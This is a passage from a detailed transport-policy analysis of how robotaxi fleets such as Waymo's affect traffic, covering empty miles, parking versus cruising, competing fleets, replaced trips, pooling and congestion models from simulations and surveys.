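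The formula also uses o, which is passenger-miles divided by the miles driven with passengers. Our World in Data's *Total monthly distance traveled by passengers in California’s driverless taxis* (2025) explains that passenger-miles are the distance of each part of a ride multiplied by the number of people in the car. The number usually quoted, passengers per trip, only approximates o. If two people ride 1 mile together and someone else rides 9 miles alone, there are 1.5 passengers per trip, but o is 11 passenger-miles divided by 10 miles, or 1.1. In 2025, Waymo carried 1.37 passengers per trip, but o was 1.32, so larger groups took somewhat shorter rides.

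| Waymo in California | Share of miles with a passenger | o | Vehicle-miles per passenger-mile |
|---|---|---|---|
| August 2023 to December 2025 (Abdelhalim) | 53.6% | 1.40, from passengers per trip | 1.33 |
| 2025 (Platform Aeronaut) | 54.9% | 1.32 | 1.38 |
| January to March 2026 (Platform Aeronaut) | 56.9% | 1.22 | 1.44 |
| April to June 2026 (Platform Aeronaut) | 58.9% | 1.52 | 1.12 |

The drop in the last row comes almost entirely from the passenger counts, which jumped from 1.26 per trip in March 2026 to 1.56 in April. The published files contain no explanation, but a change in counting seems likelier than Californians travelling in bigger groups from one month to the next. Some figures since January are also incomplete because of redactions. Still, every row is above 1, which means that Waymo has so far driven further per passenger-kilometre than someone alone in a private car would.

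### The comparison with New York

The New York report by Hunter College and Open Plans compares Waymo in California with New York's large ride-hailing services. According to Open Plans' *Robotaxis in New York City Could Spike Congestion*, Waymo drives 1.71 total miles for each mile with a passenger, and the ride-hailing cars drive 1.49. At those rates, a robotaxi would drive 14.8% more in total to cover the same number of passenger miles.

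Streetsblog NYC misread this as a 14.8% higher rate of deadheading. For each mile with a passenger, a Waymo drives 0.71 miles empty and a New York car 0.49, so the Waymo drives about 45% farther empty. Empty miles make up 41.5% of Waymo's total and 32.9% of the New York cars', so 14.8% is not the difference between those shares either. The report counts any mile with at least one passenger as one "passenger mile", however many people are aboard. This sets o to 1 in the formula for both services, so the comparison holds only if groups are about the same size in each.

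The New York report's figure of 0.71 is empty miles divided by miles with a passenger, while Abdelhalim's 46.4% is the share of all miles that were empty. Calculated the same way as the report's figure, Abdelhalim's result is 0.87. The remaining difference is probably due to the dates covered. In the California data for March 2026, total miles were exactly 1.71 times miles with a passenger, so the report most likely used that month, when the fleet drove a smaller share of its miles empty than its average since 2023. Hubbard's third-quarter figure would raise this multiplier to 1.92 and the gap with New York to 29%.

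Arielle Fleisher, who manages Waymo's policy research, gave the company's fuller reply in Streetsblog USA's *Waymo Speaks* (2026). Fleisher calls the comparison a false equivalence because empty driving depends on how close together ride requests are, and New York is much denser than California, so cars there would travel less far to the next passenger. Fleisher also repeats the company's point that it pays for its own empty miles, and adds that Uber and Lyft leave that cost to their drivers.

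Measuring the effect of removing the driver requires comparing robotaxis with ride-hailing in the same city. Fleisher puts the empty share of ride-hailing at roughly 40%, and Abdelhalim cites an estimate by Henao and others of more than 40%. Compared with these estimates, Waymo's empty share was about average in the second quarter of 2026. Part of the 14.8% gap probably reflects differences, including density, between New York and other places.

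But density mainly shortens the drive to the pick-up, which made up only 36% of Waymo's empty miles in that quarter. Cars drove the other 64% while waiting or repositioning. A dense city may reduce those miles too, because cars get their next passenger sooner, but it also has fewer places to park.

### Parking or cruising

An empty car with no request can park or keep moving, and the cheaper choice depends on the price of parking and the speed of traffic. *Autonomous taxi fleet relocation* (Wang, Correia and Lin, 2026), a simulation of The Hague, assumes that a small one-seat robotaxi costs 9.5 euro cents per kilometre to run. At that rate, an hour of driving would cost about €1.43 at 15 kilometres an hour and €0.48 at 5 kilometres an hour. If a parking space costs €3 an hour, the operator saves money by keeping the car on the road.

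Slow traffic makes cruising even cheaper, because the car covers less distance per hour. Millard-Ball (2019), in *The autonomous vehicle parking problem*, concluded that driverless cars therefore have an incentive to coordinate implicitly to create congestion. Using a traffic simulation and data from downtown San Francisco, Millard-Ball estimated that driverless cars could more than double vehicle travel to, from and within dense city centres. Besides circling, the increase includes new car trips, because avoiding the meter cuts the effective cost of parking by 90%, and longer drives to reach cheap spaces. Subsidised parking at the edge of the city would probably make congestion worse by further lowering the cost of car travel.

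A full-size robotaxi costs more per kilometre than the one-seater in The Hague, and driving it also adds wear and the risk of a crash. Waymo therefore has an incentive to avoid empty driving, but only while it has somewhere cheap to park its cars.

Open Plans estimates that a robotaxi's empty miles would rise by 1.5% for each percentage point cut from the share of waiting time it spends parked. If Waymo's cars in California parked for 33% of their waiting time instead of 58%, they would drive 37% more empty miles. A rough check against the California data for March 2026 gives the same figure, assuming that cars which can't park keep driving at the same average speed. Cars that park for 58% of their waiting time are moving for the other 42%, so moving for one more point adds 1/42, or 2.4%, to the miles driven while waiting. Those miles made up 64% of all empty miles, so the total rises by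 1.5%. In practice, an operator might also send the cars to a garage or run fewer of them.

In New York, robotaxis would add about 62,000 vehicle-miles a day if they parked for only 25% of their waiting time, according to Streetsblog NYC. That figure is consistent with a fleet of about 2,000 robotaxis, the size used in that report's other estimate.

Researchers from Ajou University, UC Irvine and UC Berkeley simulated the same problem for San Francisco, using data from Waymo and software from the company Autofleet, which summarises the results. In their model, 1,700 robotaxis serve 68,000 trips a day. Banning them from waiting at the kerb increased the fleet's total distance by nearly 60%, or over 200,000 kilometres a day. A narrower ban, covering only residential streets and metered spaces, increased empty travel by 5.4%. Fleisher expresses the main result as a cut of more than 60% in empty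 miles when cars may wait at the kerb. These figures imply that about two-fifths of the fleet's distance is driven empty with kerb waiting, and about three-fifths without it.

The researchers assume 40 trips per car per day, well above the rate Waymo appears to achieve in California, and a less busy fleet would spend more time between passengers. Chris Kucera, a transport advocate, also objects in Streetsblog SF's *San Francisco Should Not Give Free Curb Space to Waymo* (2026) that Waymo paid for the study, and that San Francisco doesn't ban kerb waiting, so the 60% is a benefit the company already has. Kucera accepts that waiting at the kerb can reduce empty driving but sees no reason to provide the space for free, since a modest fee would probably still cost an operator less than driving around. The small effect of the narrower ban supports this, because it suggests that a city can keep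 robotaxis out of its scarcest spaces without adding much traffic.

In Argonne National Laboratory's simulation of ride-hailing in the Austin area (*Rideshare Empty VMT Reduction*, 2024), parking between trips instead of cruising cut empty miles in dense districts by 25% but made passengers wait 18% longer. A cruising car is sometimes closer to the next customer. An operator competing on waiting times may decide that the extra miles are worth it, but those miles also add to traffic for other road users.

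The problem is largest outside rush hour. In *Relocating shared automated vehicles under parking constraints*, a simulation of Amsterdam, a fleet big enough for good service at the peak leaves a substantial share of its cars idle the rest of the day.

### Which empty trips cause congestion

Empty driving causes little delay on a quiet street at noon, so its effect on congestion depends on where and when it happens. In Fiedler and colleagues' model of Prague, empty driving makes up 37.7% of the distance the fleet drives. The passengers make the same trips they made in private cars, so the total distance driven rises by about 60% (0.377 / 0.623).

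Fiedler and colleagues then looked at the busiest roads. Traffic flow on a road rises with the density of cars up to a critical density, which they set at 0.08 cars per metre in each lane, or one every 12.5 metres. Beyond that point, more cars on the road means that fewer get through. They counted the cars on roads with more than half the critical density and worked out what each was doing there:

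| Purpose of the trip | Share of distance driven | Share of traffic on busy roads |
|---|---|---|
| Carrying a passenger | 62.3% | 61.3% |
| Driving to a pick-up | 12.1% | 17.3% |
| Returning to a station after a drop-off | 12.0% | 14.4% |
| Rebalancing | 13.6% | 6.9% |

Rebalancing is the largest kind of empty driving by distance but adds the least to traffic on busy roads. In the morning, passengers ride towards offices, and the empty cars return in the less busy lanes going the other way. Timing may also matter, since the distances cover the whole day while the traffic analysis is mainly of 7 to 8 a.m. Pick-up and return trips cluster around the 40 stations, and together they account for nearly a third of the traffic on busy roads.

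The station design therefore increases both congestion and distance driven, and more stations would reduce both. Simulations of other systems have produced much less extra driving. Yan, Kockelman and Gurumurthy (2020) found 13% more vehicle travel in Minneapolis–Saint Paul, close to the 10.7% in Fagnant and Kockelman's early study. But Waymo, which has no such stations, drove 1.70 miles for every mile with a passenger even in its best quarter, and Prague's simulated fleet drove 1.61. The low figures from simulations now look optimistic, at least for fleets of the present size.

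In other respects, Fiedler and colleagues underestimate congestion. Jams in their model don't spread to neighbouring roads, and cars lose no time at junctions.

### The rebalancing theorem

Zhang, Rossi and Pavone had proved a more encouraging result in 2016. As Fiedler and colleagues describe it, the theorem assumes a road network with equal capacity in both directions and constant demand for trips. If the cars with passengers can then travel without exceeding any road's capacity, the rebalancing cars can also be routed without exceeding it.

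A single bridge into a city centre shows why. Suppose it can carry 1,200 cars an hour each way. Every hour, 1,000 robotaxis bring passengers in and 300 take passengers out, leaving 700 extra cars in the centre. To keep the numbers steady, the operator sends 700 empty cars back. Outbound traffic is then 300 + 700 = 1,000 cars, the same as inbound. If the inbound traffic fits on the bridge and the outbound side is equally wide, the outbound traffic must fit too. The same count works for any line that divides the city into two parts. Because empty cars are interchangeable, the count can be turned into actual routes.

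The theorem still allows some delay, because its limit is a road's capacity and roads slow down before they reach it. Under the Bureau of Public Roads formula, increasing traffic from 300 to 1,000 cars an hour makes the outbound crossing take about 7% longer.

Prague departs from the theorem's assumptions in several ways, the most important probably being that many of its roads are already over capacity at the peak. If 1,300 cars an hour need to enter the city over a bridge built for 1,200, the theorem's condition fails before the fleet rebalances any empty cars, so the theorem no longer applies. Cities worried about robotaxi traffic are likely to be in this position.

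How much empty cars add to congestion also depends on their routes. Zhang, Rossi and Pavone proved that good routes exist, but an operator still has to find and use them. The simulated cars in Prague take the shortest path regardless of traffic. Better software could take traffic into account, but the company would have to accept longer empty trips to benefit other road users.

Treating demand as constant is a fair approximation if it changes slowly compared with the length of a trip, but Fiedler and colleagues point out that traffic can grow sharply between 6:00 and 6:30, while a half-hour trip is still under way. Prague's road network also doesn't have equal capacity in both directions. The researchers could not tell how much of the 6.9% came from poor routing and how much from the other unmet assumptions.

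The two results conflict less than they seem to. Rebalancing in Prague had only a mild effect on traffic, as the theorem suggests. Most of the empty cars on busy roads were instead driving to pick up passengers or returning to a station.

In Wang and colleagues' simulation of The Hague, the fleets did no rebalancing between 7:30 and 11:00 in the morning because nearly every car was busy with customers. However, the fleets served only about 72% of the trips in the model, and private cars made the rest. An operator that wanted to serve everyone would need more cars, and some of them would probably be free to rebalance during the morning peak.

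### What happens when fleets compete

The discussion so far assumes that one company owns the whole fleet, as most simulations do. San Francisco and other cities may well have several competing companies, and each can send only its own cars to its own customers.

If idle cars are scattered at random with a density of ρ per square kilometre, the straight-line distance from a customer to the nearest one averages 1 / (2√ρ) kilometres. With four idle cars per square kilometre, that is 250 metres. If two companies each own half of the cars and every customer uses only one app, the average rises to 354 metres. With four companies of equal size, it is 500 metres, twice the original distance. In general, splitting a fleet into n equal parts multiplies the average pick-up distance by √n.

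The rule gives a moderate effect for Waymo in the second quarter of 2026, when the average ride involved 1.0 mile of driving to the pick-up and 6.7 miles in total. If two rivals split the same cars and customers, the average drive to the pick-up would be 1.4 miles, which would increase the total by about 6%. This estimate is rough because cars aren't scattered at random and dispatchers can assign a car before it has finished its previous ride. Riders who check both apps and take the nearer car would undo much of the increase.

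Rebalancing also becomes less efficient when two companies split the market. One may have a spare car on a street where the other is short, and they may send empty cars past each other in opposite directions. Random changes in demand cause more of this extra driving than the morning commute does, because any fleet has to send empty cars back from the offices. Pooling rides becomes harder too, because each company has fewer passengers to match.

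Wang and colleagues are among the few to have simulated competing fleets. In their simulation, three operators with about 830 cars each share the morning's trips in The Hague, and each passenger can use only one operator. Each fleet drives empty for about 25% of its distance. Only one operator rebalances its cars. It drives 1,745 kilometres to do so but saves about 1,200 kilometres on pick-ups, even though it serves about 4% more trips. Its empty distance per trip is therefore almost the same as its rivals', at about 1.6 kilometres, but its customers wait a minute less.

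When one operator enlarged its fleet by up to 60%, its competitors' passengers waited longer and their journeys took up to four minutes more because of the added traffic. The expanding company gains customers, while much of the delay falls on others. Neither set of scenarios merges the three fleets, so it is unclear how much of the 25% comes from splitting the market.

Early operations in California suggest that smaller fleets may drive farther to reach each passenger. Zoox's small pilot there made about 13,000 trips in June 2026, compared with Waymo's 1.3 million. According to Platform Aeronaut, 55–57% of Zoox's miles in May and June were empty, and its cars drove about 1.5 miles to each pick-up, about 50% farther than Waymo's. With 1.2 passengers per trip, Zoox drove about 1.9 vehicle-miles per passenger-mile. Fleet size is not the only possible cause, since Zoox is new and serves different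 areas, but a city with five fleets like this would have far more empty driving than one with a single fleet carrying the same passengers.

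## Which trips the fleet replaces, adds or combines

The traffic a robotaxi ride adds depends on how far the car drives empty and on how the passenger would otherwise have travelled. By Abdelhalim's totals, the average Waymo trip in California up to the end of 2025 involved 6.3 miles of driving, 3.4 with the passenger and 2.9 empty. If the passenger would otherwise have driven the 3.4 miles alone, the ride adds 2.9 miles of traffic, but if it replaces a bus trip it adds all 6.3, because the bus runs anyway.

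| What the passenger would have done | Driving avoided (miles) | Net driving added (miles) |
|---|---|---|
| Taken a bus | 0 | 6.3 |
| Stayed at home | 0 | 6.3 |
| Walked 0.8 miles | 0 | 3.7 |
| Driven alone | 3.4 | 2.9 |
| Used ride-hailing | 5.6 | 0.7 |
| Got a lift from someone who then drove back | 6.7 | −0.4 |

The walk is shorter than the other trips because few people would walk 3.4 miles. If the empty distance stays the same, the robotaxi drives more than three times as far empty as it does with the passenger. The ride-hailing figure assumes that 40% of miles are empty. Waymo's share was 41% in its best quarter, and at that rate the difference between robotaxis and ride-hailing almost disappears.

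The bus figure would fall only slightly if the transit agency responded by running fewer buses, because a bus with 20 people aboard drives 0.17 miles per passenger on a trip of this length.

### What ride-hailing replaced

Of the services that many people have used for years, ride-hailing is the closest to an automated on-demand fleet. In *Barriers to Reducing the Carbon Footprint of Transportation Part 1*, Giller, Compostella and colleagues (2024) analysed a survey from 2018 and 2019 that tracked Californians by phone for a week. After a ride-hailing trip, participants said how they would have travelled if Uber and Lyft did not exist. Of 7,333 trips, 30% replaced public transport and 5.8% would not have been made otherwise. This induced demand was most likely for leisure trips and late at night. In total, about 47% of trips replaced public transport, carpooling, walking or cycling, according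 to UC Davis, where most of the team works.

Giller and colleagues review other American surveys with similar results. In Boston, 59% of ride-hailing passengers would otherwise have used public transport, walked, cycled or not travelled, and one estimate for large metropolitan areas is about 60%. In most studies, 5–7% of trips are entirely new, although the figure ranges from 0.4% to 12.2%.

Giller and colleagues also give a full breakdown for commuters, weighted to represent the population of four regions. Without ride-hailing, 28% of their ride-hailing trips would have been by taxi, 19% in their own car, 12% in someone else's, 21% by public transport and 9% on foot or by bicycle, while 8% would not have happened. If robotaxi riders had the same alternatives, taxis drove as much as ride-hailing cars do, and people who give lifts would have made the journey anyway, each robotaxi ride would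 add about 3.8 miles of driving, or three-fifths of the distance the robotaxi drives.

That figure is probably too high for today's robotaxis, because their passengers can also choose ride-hailing. If half of robotaxi rides replaced ride-hailing and the rest followed the commuters' pattern, the average would fall to about 2.2 miles.

The survey question also inflates the estimate. Someone who sold her car two years ago because she could rely on Uber will truthfully answer that she would have taken the bus today. The survey then records a lost bus trip, although without Uber she would still be driving.

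Measurements of traffic avoid this problem. In *Do transportation network companies decrease or increase congestion?*, Erhardt, Roy and colleagues (2019) combined data from the app interfaces of two ride-hailing companies in San Francisco with observed travel times. Vehicles lost 62% more hours to weekday delays in 2016 than in 2010. The researchers estimate that the increase would have been 22% without ride-hailing, which means ride-hailing made delay in 2016 about a third higher.

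*TNCs and Congestion* (2018), by the county's transport agency, SFCTA, attributes 51% of the added delay and 47% of the added vehicle-miles to ride-hailing, and most of the rest to growth in jobs and population. Erhardt and colleagues' figures imply a larger share of the added delay, about 65%. One likely reason for the gap is that delay grows faster than traffic, so ride-hailing and new jobs together cause more delay than the sum of what each would cause alone, and analysts have to decide how to divide the excess.

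San Francisco is dense and has good public transport, so many ride-hailing passengers there had an alternative to driving. Robotaxis would not repeat the whole increase where they replace trips that ride-hailing cars already make, but they could add to it if lower fares or easier rides attracted new passengers.

### Households with a chauffeur

Researchers in California gave households a chauffeur to simulate owning a self-driving car, because surveys of Uber passengers can't show how people behave when a car drives itself. The chauffeur drove the family's own car and could also run errands without them. The pilot, *Projecting travelers into a world of self driving vehicles* (2018), had 13 participants in the San Francisco Bay Area, each with 60 free hours of service in one week. Harb, Malik and colleagues repeated the experiment with 43 households around Sacramento in *Simulating Life with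 Personally-Owned Autonomous Vehicles through a Naturalistic Experiment* (2022). Thirty-four households had a chauffeur for one week and nine for two, and the researchers compared all the households' travel with ordinary weeks before and after.

Vehicle-miles rose by 60%. The chauffeured car alone drove 114% more, compared with 82% more in the pilot. The chauffeur drove 47.5% of the additional miles with nobody else aboard, mostly to fetch people or take the car home after dropping them off. The abstract's claim that empty trips made up over half of the increase is true only if one includes another 6.1% in which the chauffeur carried only children, friends or relatives from outside the household.

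Adults in the households made hardly any more trips than before, but they went further and changed how they travelled. Public transport trips fell by 71%, ride-hailing trips by 58% and cycling trips by 37%. The public transport figure is shaky because only nine of the 43 households used public transport in ordinary weeks. The increase in driving ranged from 3% in one household to 700% in another.

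Of the 862 households invited, 43 took part, and they were far from typical. In these households, 88% of adults had a university degree, compared with 29% in the region, and two-thirds of participants said they couldn't wait for self-driving cars. A third said they had moved some activities into the chauffeur week, and some may have treated it as a holiday. Leaving out trips that started or ended outside the Sacramento region reduces the increase from 60% to 44%.

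Other features of the experiment limited car use. About half of participants said the chauffeur's presence made them or their passengers uncomfortable, and 70% thought they would have used a real self-driving car more. One participant cancelled a late trip because she wanted the chauffeur early the next morning. The study also left out households without a car, who might have changed their travel most.

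The bigger difficulty in applying the experiment to AMoD is that it imitated a family-owned self-driving car. Participants paid for fuel, tolls and parking, so another trip cost them little, whereas a robotaxi passenger pays a fare every time. A privately owned car also has to drive home or wait for its family, while a robotaxi can pick up someone else nearby. Excluding empty trips, vehicle-miles in the experiment rose by 33%. That figure is the better guide to how much further people might ride in a fleet, but it is probably still too high because robotaxis charge by the ride.

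### What robotaxi passengers do now

Researchers could now ask robotaxi passengers what they would have done otherwise, but recent surveys deal mostly with who rides and how safe people feel. In surveys from early 2026, the share of Americans who had ridden in a driverless car was 5% according to Pew Research Center's *5% of Americans say they’ve ridden in a driverless car* (2026) and 7% according to Batur and Pendyala's *America meets the self-driving car*. The USC Schaeffer Center found that 5% of Los Angeles residents had used a driverless service in the past year, while about 28% had used ordinary ride-hailing. In *Trust in the wild*, Guirado, Oum and colleagues (2026) studied trust in the cars among 376 robotaxi passengers in the San Francisco Bay Area.

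*From Trial to Deployment* (Cai and Wang, 2025) surveyed 336 people in Wuhan, where Baidu runs a large robotaxi fleet. Respondents ranked a robotaxi, a taxi or ride-hailing car, public transport and a private car for ten hypothetical trips of 4 to 18 kilometres. Sensitivity to cost was among the strongest predictors of choosing the robotaxi. The paper describes its respondents as actual users, but 40% had never ridden in a robotaxi. It also puts robotaxi fares at roughly a third of taxi fares, but in its sample trip the robotaxi costs 10.42 yuan and the taxi 12. The bus or metro costs 2 yuan, so for people who watch their spending, subsidised robotaxis in Wuhan probably compete more with taxis than with public transport.

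YipitData's *Uber Riders Who Adopted Waymo Grew Total Rideshare Trips 11.0%* (2026) uses receipts to track 268 established Uber customers in Los Angeles, Phoenix and the San Francisco Bay Area who began using Waymo in the second half of 2025. In the first half of 2026, they took an average of 25.3 rides across Uber, Lyft and Waymo, up from 22.8 a year earlier. Among customers who never tried Waymo, the average fell from 12.9 to 11.4.

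Uber lost a similar share of its rides from each group, 13.8% from the first and 13.2% from the second. If Waymo had mainly replaced Uber, the first figure should have been much larger. The new Waymo rides therefore seem to have largely replaced other travel, perhaps by Lyft, private car or bus, and some may be entirely new trips. This also complicates the picture in Los Angeles, where one researcher told LAist she wondered whether Waymo had caused a small drop in ordinary ride-hailing.

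The sample is small, though, and these people chose to try Waymo. They were already heavy Uber users, and people whose need for rides is growing have more reason to try a new app. YipitData calls the result an association.

*Examining the determinants of robotaxi demand in San Francisco* found more robotaxi trips in walkable districts with many jobs and a mix of homes and businesses. People there can often walk or take a bus, so robotaxis plausibly replace some walking and bus trips. But they may also replace ride-hailing trips, since ride-hailing companies do much of their business in such districts.

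### Replacing buses and trains

Basu, Araldo and colleagues (2018), in *Automated Mobility-on-Demand vs. Mass Transit*, used SimMobility to compare three scenarios in the virtual city of 351,000 people, whose travel habits resemble Singapore's. The first scenario left the city as it was. In the second, AMoD replaced every bus and train. In the third, it joined the existing services and also carried people to and from railway stations. AMoD fares were 40% below taxi fares, and two passengers could share a car if neither the wait nor the detour exceeded ten minutes.

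Without AMoD, the average queue in the morning peak was 6.6 metres long on roads that had one. It grew to 49 metres when AMoD joined the other services and to 229 metres when it replaced public transport. Later in the day, the queues nearly disappeared in the first two cases, but without public transport they grew to 1,100 metres because the morning's traffic jam never cleared. Basu and colleagues kept the fleet well below peak demand because more cars would only have lengthened the queues.

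The fleet was not especially inefficient without public transport. It carried 1.80 people per car and drove 55% of its distance with passengers, compared with 1.47 people and 60% with public transport. If those occupancy averages leave out empty driving, the fleet drove 1.01 kilometres per passenger-kilometre without public transport and 1.13 with it. Pooling worked better in the city without public transport, but people who had travelled by train, off the roads entirely, were now in cars, and traffic seized up. Basu and colleagues estimate that a single bus has the capacity of about 30 cars.

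When AMoD joined the existing services, bus use fell and rail use rose. Basu and colleagues attribute the rise in rail use to easier trips to the station. In setting up the simulation, they assumed that getting to or from a station by robotaxi would take 87.5% less time than walking, plus a five-minute wait, though later runs used simulated times. Trains in the model didn't become more crowded or less frequent as passengers shifted. The rise in rail use is therefore a less certain finding than the failure of a city without public transport, and Basu and colleagues call the study preliminary and warn against generalising from it.

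Nguyen-Phuoc, Zhou and colleagues (2023), in *Examining the effects of Automated Mobility-on-Demand services on public transport systems*, also used SimMobility but varied access to private cars. When they added AMoD to the existing ways of travelling, public transport lost a significant share of trips and demand on the roads was heavy. When they also banned human-driven private cars, public transport use rose and congestion fell. The ban probably helped public transport more than AMoD did, because people who could no longer drive had to choose between the two.

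### Pooled rides

Pooling could let the fleet carry the same people with much less driving. A pooled ride covers the shared part of two passengers' routes once instead of twice, and it usually needs one empty drive to a pick-up instead of two. Any detour reduces the saving. Anna and Ben's separate rides took 24 vehicle-kilometres. Pooling them saved 7 kilometres on the route and 3 on the empty drive to a pick-up, leaving 14.

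The more requests a fleet receives, the more likely it is that two trips can be combined. From New York's taxi records, which contain a great many trips, Santi and others calculated in 2014 that combining trips could reduce the total distance driven by 40% or more with little inconvenience to passengers. The calculation assumes that passengers would agree to share.

Giller and colleagues report that most Uber and Lyft passengers ride without strangers, and that ride-hailing cars in California carried 7% fewer people on average than the state's passenger cars overall. In their pre-pandemic sample of trips by one or two people, 36.5% were booked as pooled rides. A booking does not guarantee a match, so some of those passengers still had the car to themselves at a discount. Waymo averages 1.4 passengers per trip, and those who ride together are probably mostly friends and families who booked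 together.

Pooled rides take longer and arrive less predictably. Giller and colleagues found that people were less likely to choose them when travelling to work, errands or a connecting train than when going home. If an employer paid, so that the passenger didn't get the discount, the odds of pooling (the chance that someone pools divided by the chance that they don't) fell by about 88%. Travelling with a companion cut the odds by two-thirds, since two people who already split the fare save less by adding another passenger.

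Some people also dislike sharing a car with strangers, and the absence of a driver may make them more reluctant. Among the 8,567 American adults in Batur and Pendyala's survey, 24.7% would feel comfortable riding alone in a driverless car and 16.1% would feel comfortable sharing one with strangers. People who had already ridden in a driverless car were more than four times as likely to be comfortable with sharing. The experience may have reassured them, or people who already trusted the cars may have been more likely to try one.

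Lower fares could discourage pooling further, because a percentage discount saves riders less money when the fare is lower, while the detour takes just as long. Suppose pooled rides cost 30% less, and Clara, the commuter in the earlier example, would pay $2.50 to avoid a ten-minute detour. At the taxi fare of $12.84, pooling would save her $3.85, so she would accept the detour. If automation halves the fare, pooling would save her only $1.93, so she would ride alone. An operator could offer a larger discount to compensate.

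The effect of pooling on traffic also depends on how the passengers would otherwise have travelled. Giller and colleagues found that pooled rides were more likely than solo ones to replace public transport. If Anna and Ben would each have driven, their pooled ride cuts the distance driven from 18 kilometres to 14. If both would have taken the bus, all 14 kilometres are additional. Discounts for sharing can therefore add traffic when they attract bus passengers, even though each car carries more people.

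### Households that give up a car

The best reason to expect less driving in the long run is that people with access to a fleet may stop owning cars. Someone who has already paid for a car and its insurance considers only the cost of fuel and parking when deciding whether to drive. Without the car, they see a price for every ride, so walking or taking the train looks more attractive.

A household that replaces its car with robotaxis reduces traffic only if it also travels much less by car. Waymo's cars in California carry a passenger for an average of 53.6% of their miles, so a household that used to drive 100 miles a week and now rides 53.6 miles in robotaxis causes the same 100 miles of driving as before. At that share, it has to cut its car travel by more than 46% to reduce traffic, assuming that it travels in groups of the same size.

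How many households would need to do this depends on how often everyone else rides. The calculation here assumes a household that drives 185 miles a week, the midpoint of the 127 to 243 miles driven by the middle third of households in the regional survey from which Harb and colleagues recruited. It also assumes that each robotaxi ride by other people adds 3.8 miles, as in the estimate from commuters' alternatives. YipitData's figures imply that the Waymo customers in its sample took at most about nine Waymo rides in six months, or one every three weeks. The table compares riders like these with people who ride every day.

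| Former car miles now ridden in robotaxis | Driving saved per household each week | Households needed per 100 other riders, one ride every three weeks | Households needed per 100 other riders, one ride a day |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 150 miles | 1 | 18 |
| 30% | 81 miles | 2 | 33 |
| 50% | 12 miles | 11 | 214 |
| 60% | none; driving rises by 22 miles | no number suffices | no number suffices |

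Two households that give up their cars and replace only 30% of their driving with robotaxis offset the driving added by a hundred occasional riders. If robotaxis become cheap enough for daily use, it would take one such household for every three riders. Fares low enough to persuade people to sell their cars would also encourage everyone else to ride more.

The evidence on whether people give up cars comes mostly from ride-hailing. In one American study that Giller and colleagues cite, around 10% of users had postponed buying a car. Another surveyed people after Uber and Lyft suspended service in Austin, Texas, and found that 45% had switched to personal vehicles and 8.9% said they had bought one. These shares are well above 2%, but a postponed purchase may concern a second car or a replacement for an old one, and neither study shows that households had halved their driving. In San Francisco,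 the delays that Erhardt and colleagues measured should already reflect any driving that ride-hailing users avoided by not owning a car, yet delay still grew much more than they estimate it would have without ride-hailing.

The chauffeur experiment suggests that families could manage with fewer cars. Households with a chauffeured car drove their other cars 53% less, and one participant imagined owning one car instead of two. But the households' total driving rose by 60%, partly because the chauffeured car travelled empty between family members.

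Most studies of automated mobility-on-demand (AMoD) that use SimMobility don't model changes in car ownership, because they don't use the program's long-term component. In Nguyen-Phuoc and colleagues' study, a ban removes every privately driven car, and former drivers can choose buses and trains. Congestion falls and public transport gains passengers. In Fiedler and colleagues' model of Prague, all former drivers move into robotaxis, and total driving rises.

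## How added vehicles slow traffic: the Singapore simulations

Estimating a fleet's effect on traffic requires knowing how speeds change with the number of vehicles in a city. Oh and colleagues studied this relationship for a large simulated AMoD service in Singapore in 2030, using the macroscopic fundamental diagram.

### The macroscopic fundamental diagram

The macroscopic fundamental diagram (MFD) is the relation, for a whole road network, between the number of vehicles on it and the distance they cover per hour. Average speed connects the two:

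distance per hour = number of vehicles × average speed

If speed never changed, twice as many vehicles would cover twice the distance. But vehicles slow each other down. Take an invented town where the average speed is 50 kilometres an hour on empty roads and falls steadily to zero when 2,000 vehicles fill them:

| Vehicles on the road | Average speed (km/h) | Distance covered per hour (km) |
|---|---|---|
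| 200 | 45 | 9,000 |
| 600 | 35 | 21,000 |
| 1,000 | 25 | 25,000 |
| 1,400 | 15 | 21,000 |

Increasing the number of vehicles by two-thirds, from 600 to 1,000, raises the total distance driven by only 19%. The 400 added vehicles drive 10,000 kilometres in the hour, but the original 600 drive 6,000 kilometres less than before, so the total rises by 4,000 kilometres. Adding another 400 vehicles reduces the total, because the distance driven by the first 1,000 falls by more than the new vehicles drive.

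Greenshields described this kind of relation for a single street in 1935, according to *A comparative study of Macroscopic Fundamental Diagrams of arterial road networks* (2011). It is less obvious that a city with thousands of different streets should follow one curve. *Existence of urban-scale macroscopic fundamental diagrams* (Geroliminis and Daganzo, 2008) gave the first strong evidence that a city can, from a field experiment in Yokohama, Japan. Readings from individual road sensors were widely scattered, but the combined readings lay along a clear curve with almost no scatter. Researchers have since found such curves in other cities, including Zurich, Rome, Shenzhen and Brisbane.

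Not every network has a clear macroscopic fundamental diagram. *Properties of a well-defined Macroscopic Fundamental Diagram for urban traffic* identifies how vehicles are spread over the network as one of the key conditions for having one.

### Why traffic recovers slowly after the peak

Suppose the invented town has two equal districts, each of which comes to a standstill at 1,000 vehicles. If 1,000 vehicles divide evenly between them, they all move at 25 kilometres an hour and together cover 25,000 kilometres in an hour. If 800 crowd into one district, they move at 10 kilometres an hour while the other 200 move at 40. The total falls to 16,000 kilometres, 36% less with the same number of vehicles.

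Congestion can also spread without any added vehicles. When a stretch of road is full, vehicles behind it can't enter, so the queue grows backwards into other streets and blocks people who weren't heading for the original jam. *The Spatial Variability of Vehicle Densities as Determinant of Urban Network Capacity* (2011) describes a simulation of vehicles moving at random around a road network. Flow was highest at 35 vehicles per kilometre. From 40, it declined over time even though the number of vehicles stayed constant.

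A rush hour can leave a city in this uneven state. Vehicles fill many roads as the peak builds, but afterwards the quiet roads clear first while the worst jams remain. The city may have as many vehicles on its roads at 9:00 as at 7:15, but they cover less distance per hour. Traffic engineers call this hysteresis. On a graph of distance covered per hour against the number of vehicles, the line rises along one path and returns along a lower one, forming a clockwise loop. Gayah and Daganzo's stability analysis suggested that clockwise loops should be typical and anticlockwise ones rare. In their simulations, the loops shrank when drivers rerouted to avoid congestion.

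### Singapore in 2030

The Singapore results come from two linked studies. *Assessing the impacts of automated mobility-on-demand through agent-based simulation* (Oh, Seshadri and colleagues, 2020) modelled demand, the fleet and traffic together. *Impacts of Automated Mobility-on-Demand on traffic dynamics, energy and emissions* (Oh, Lentzakis and colleagues, 2021), the journal version of the second study, took its fleet sizes from the first and used the MFD to examine the traffic more closely.

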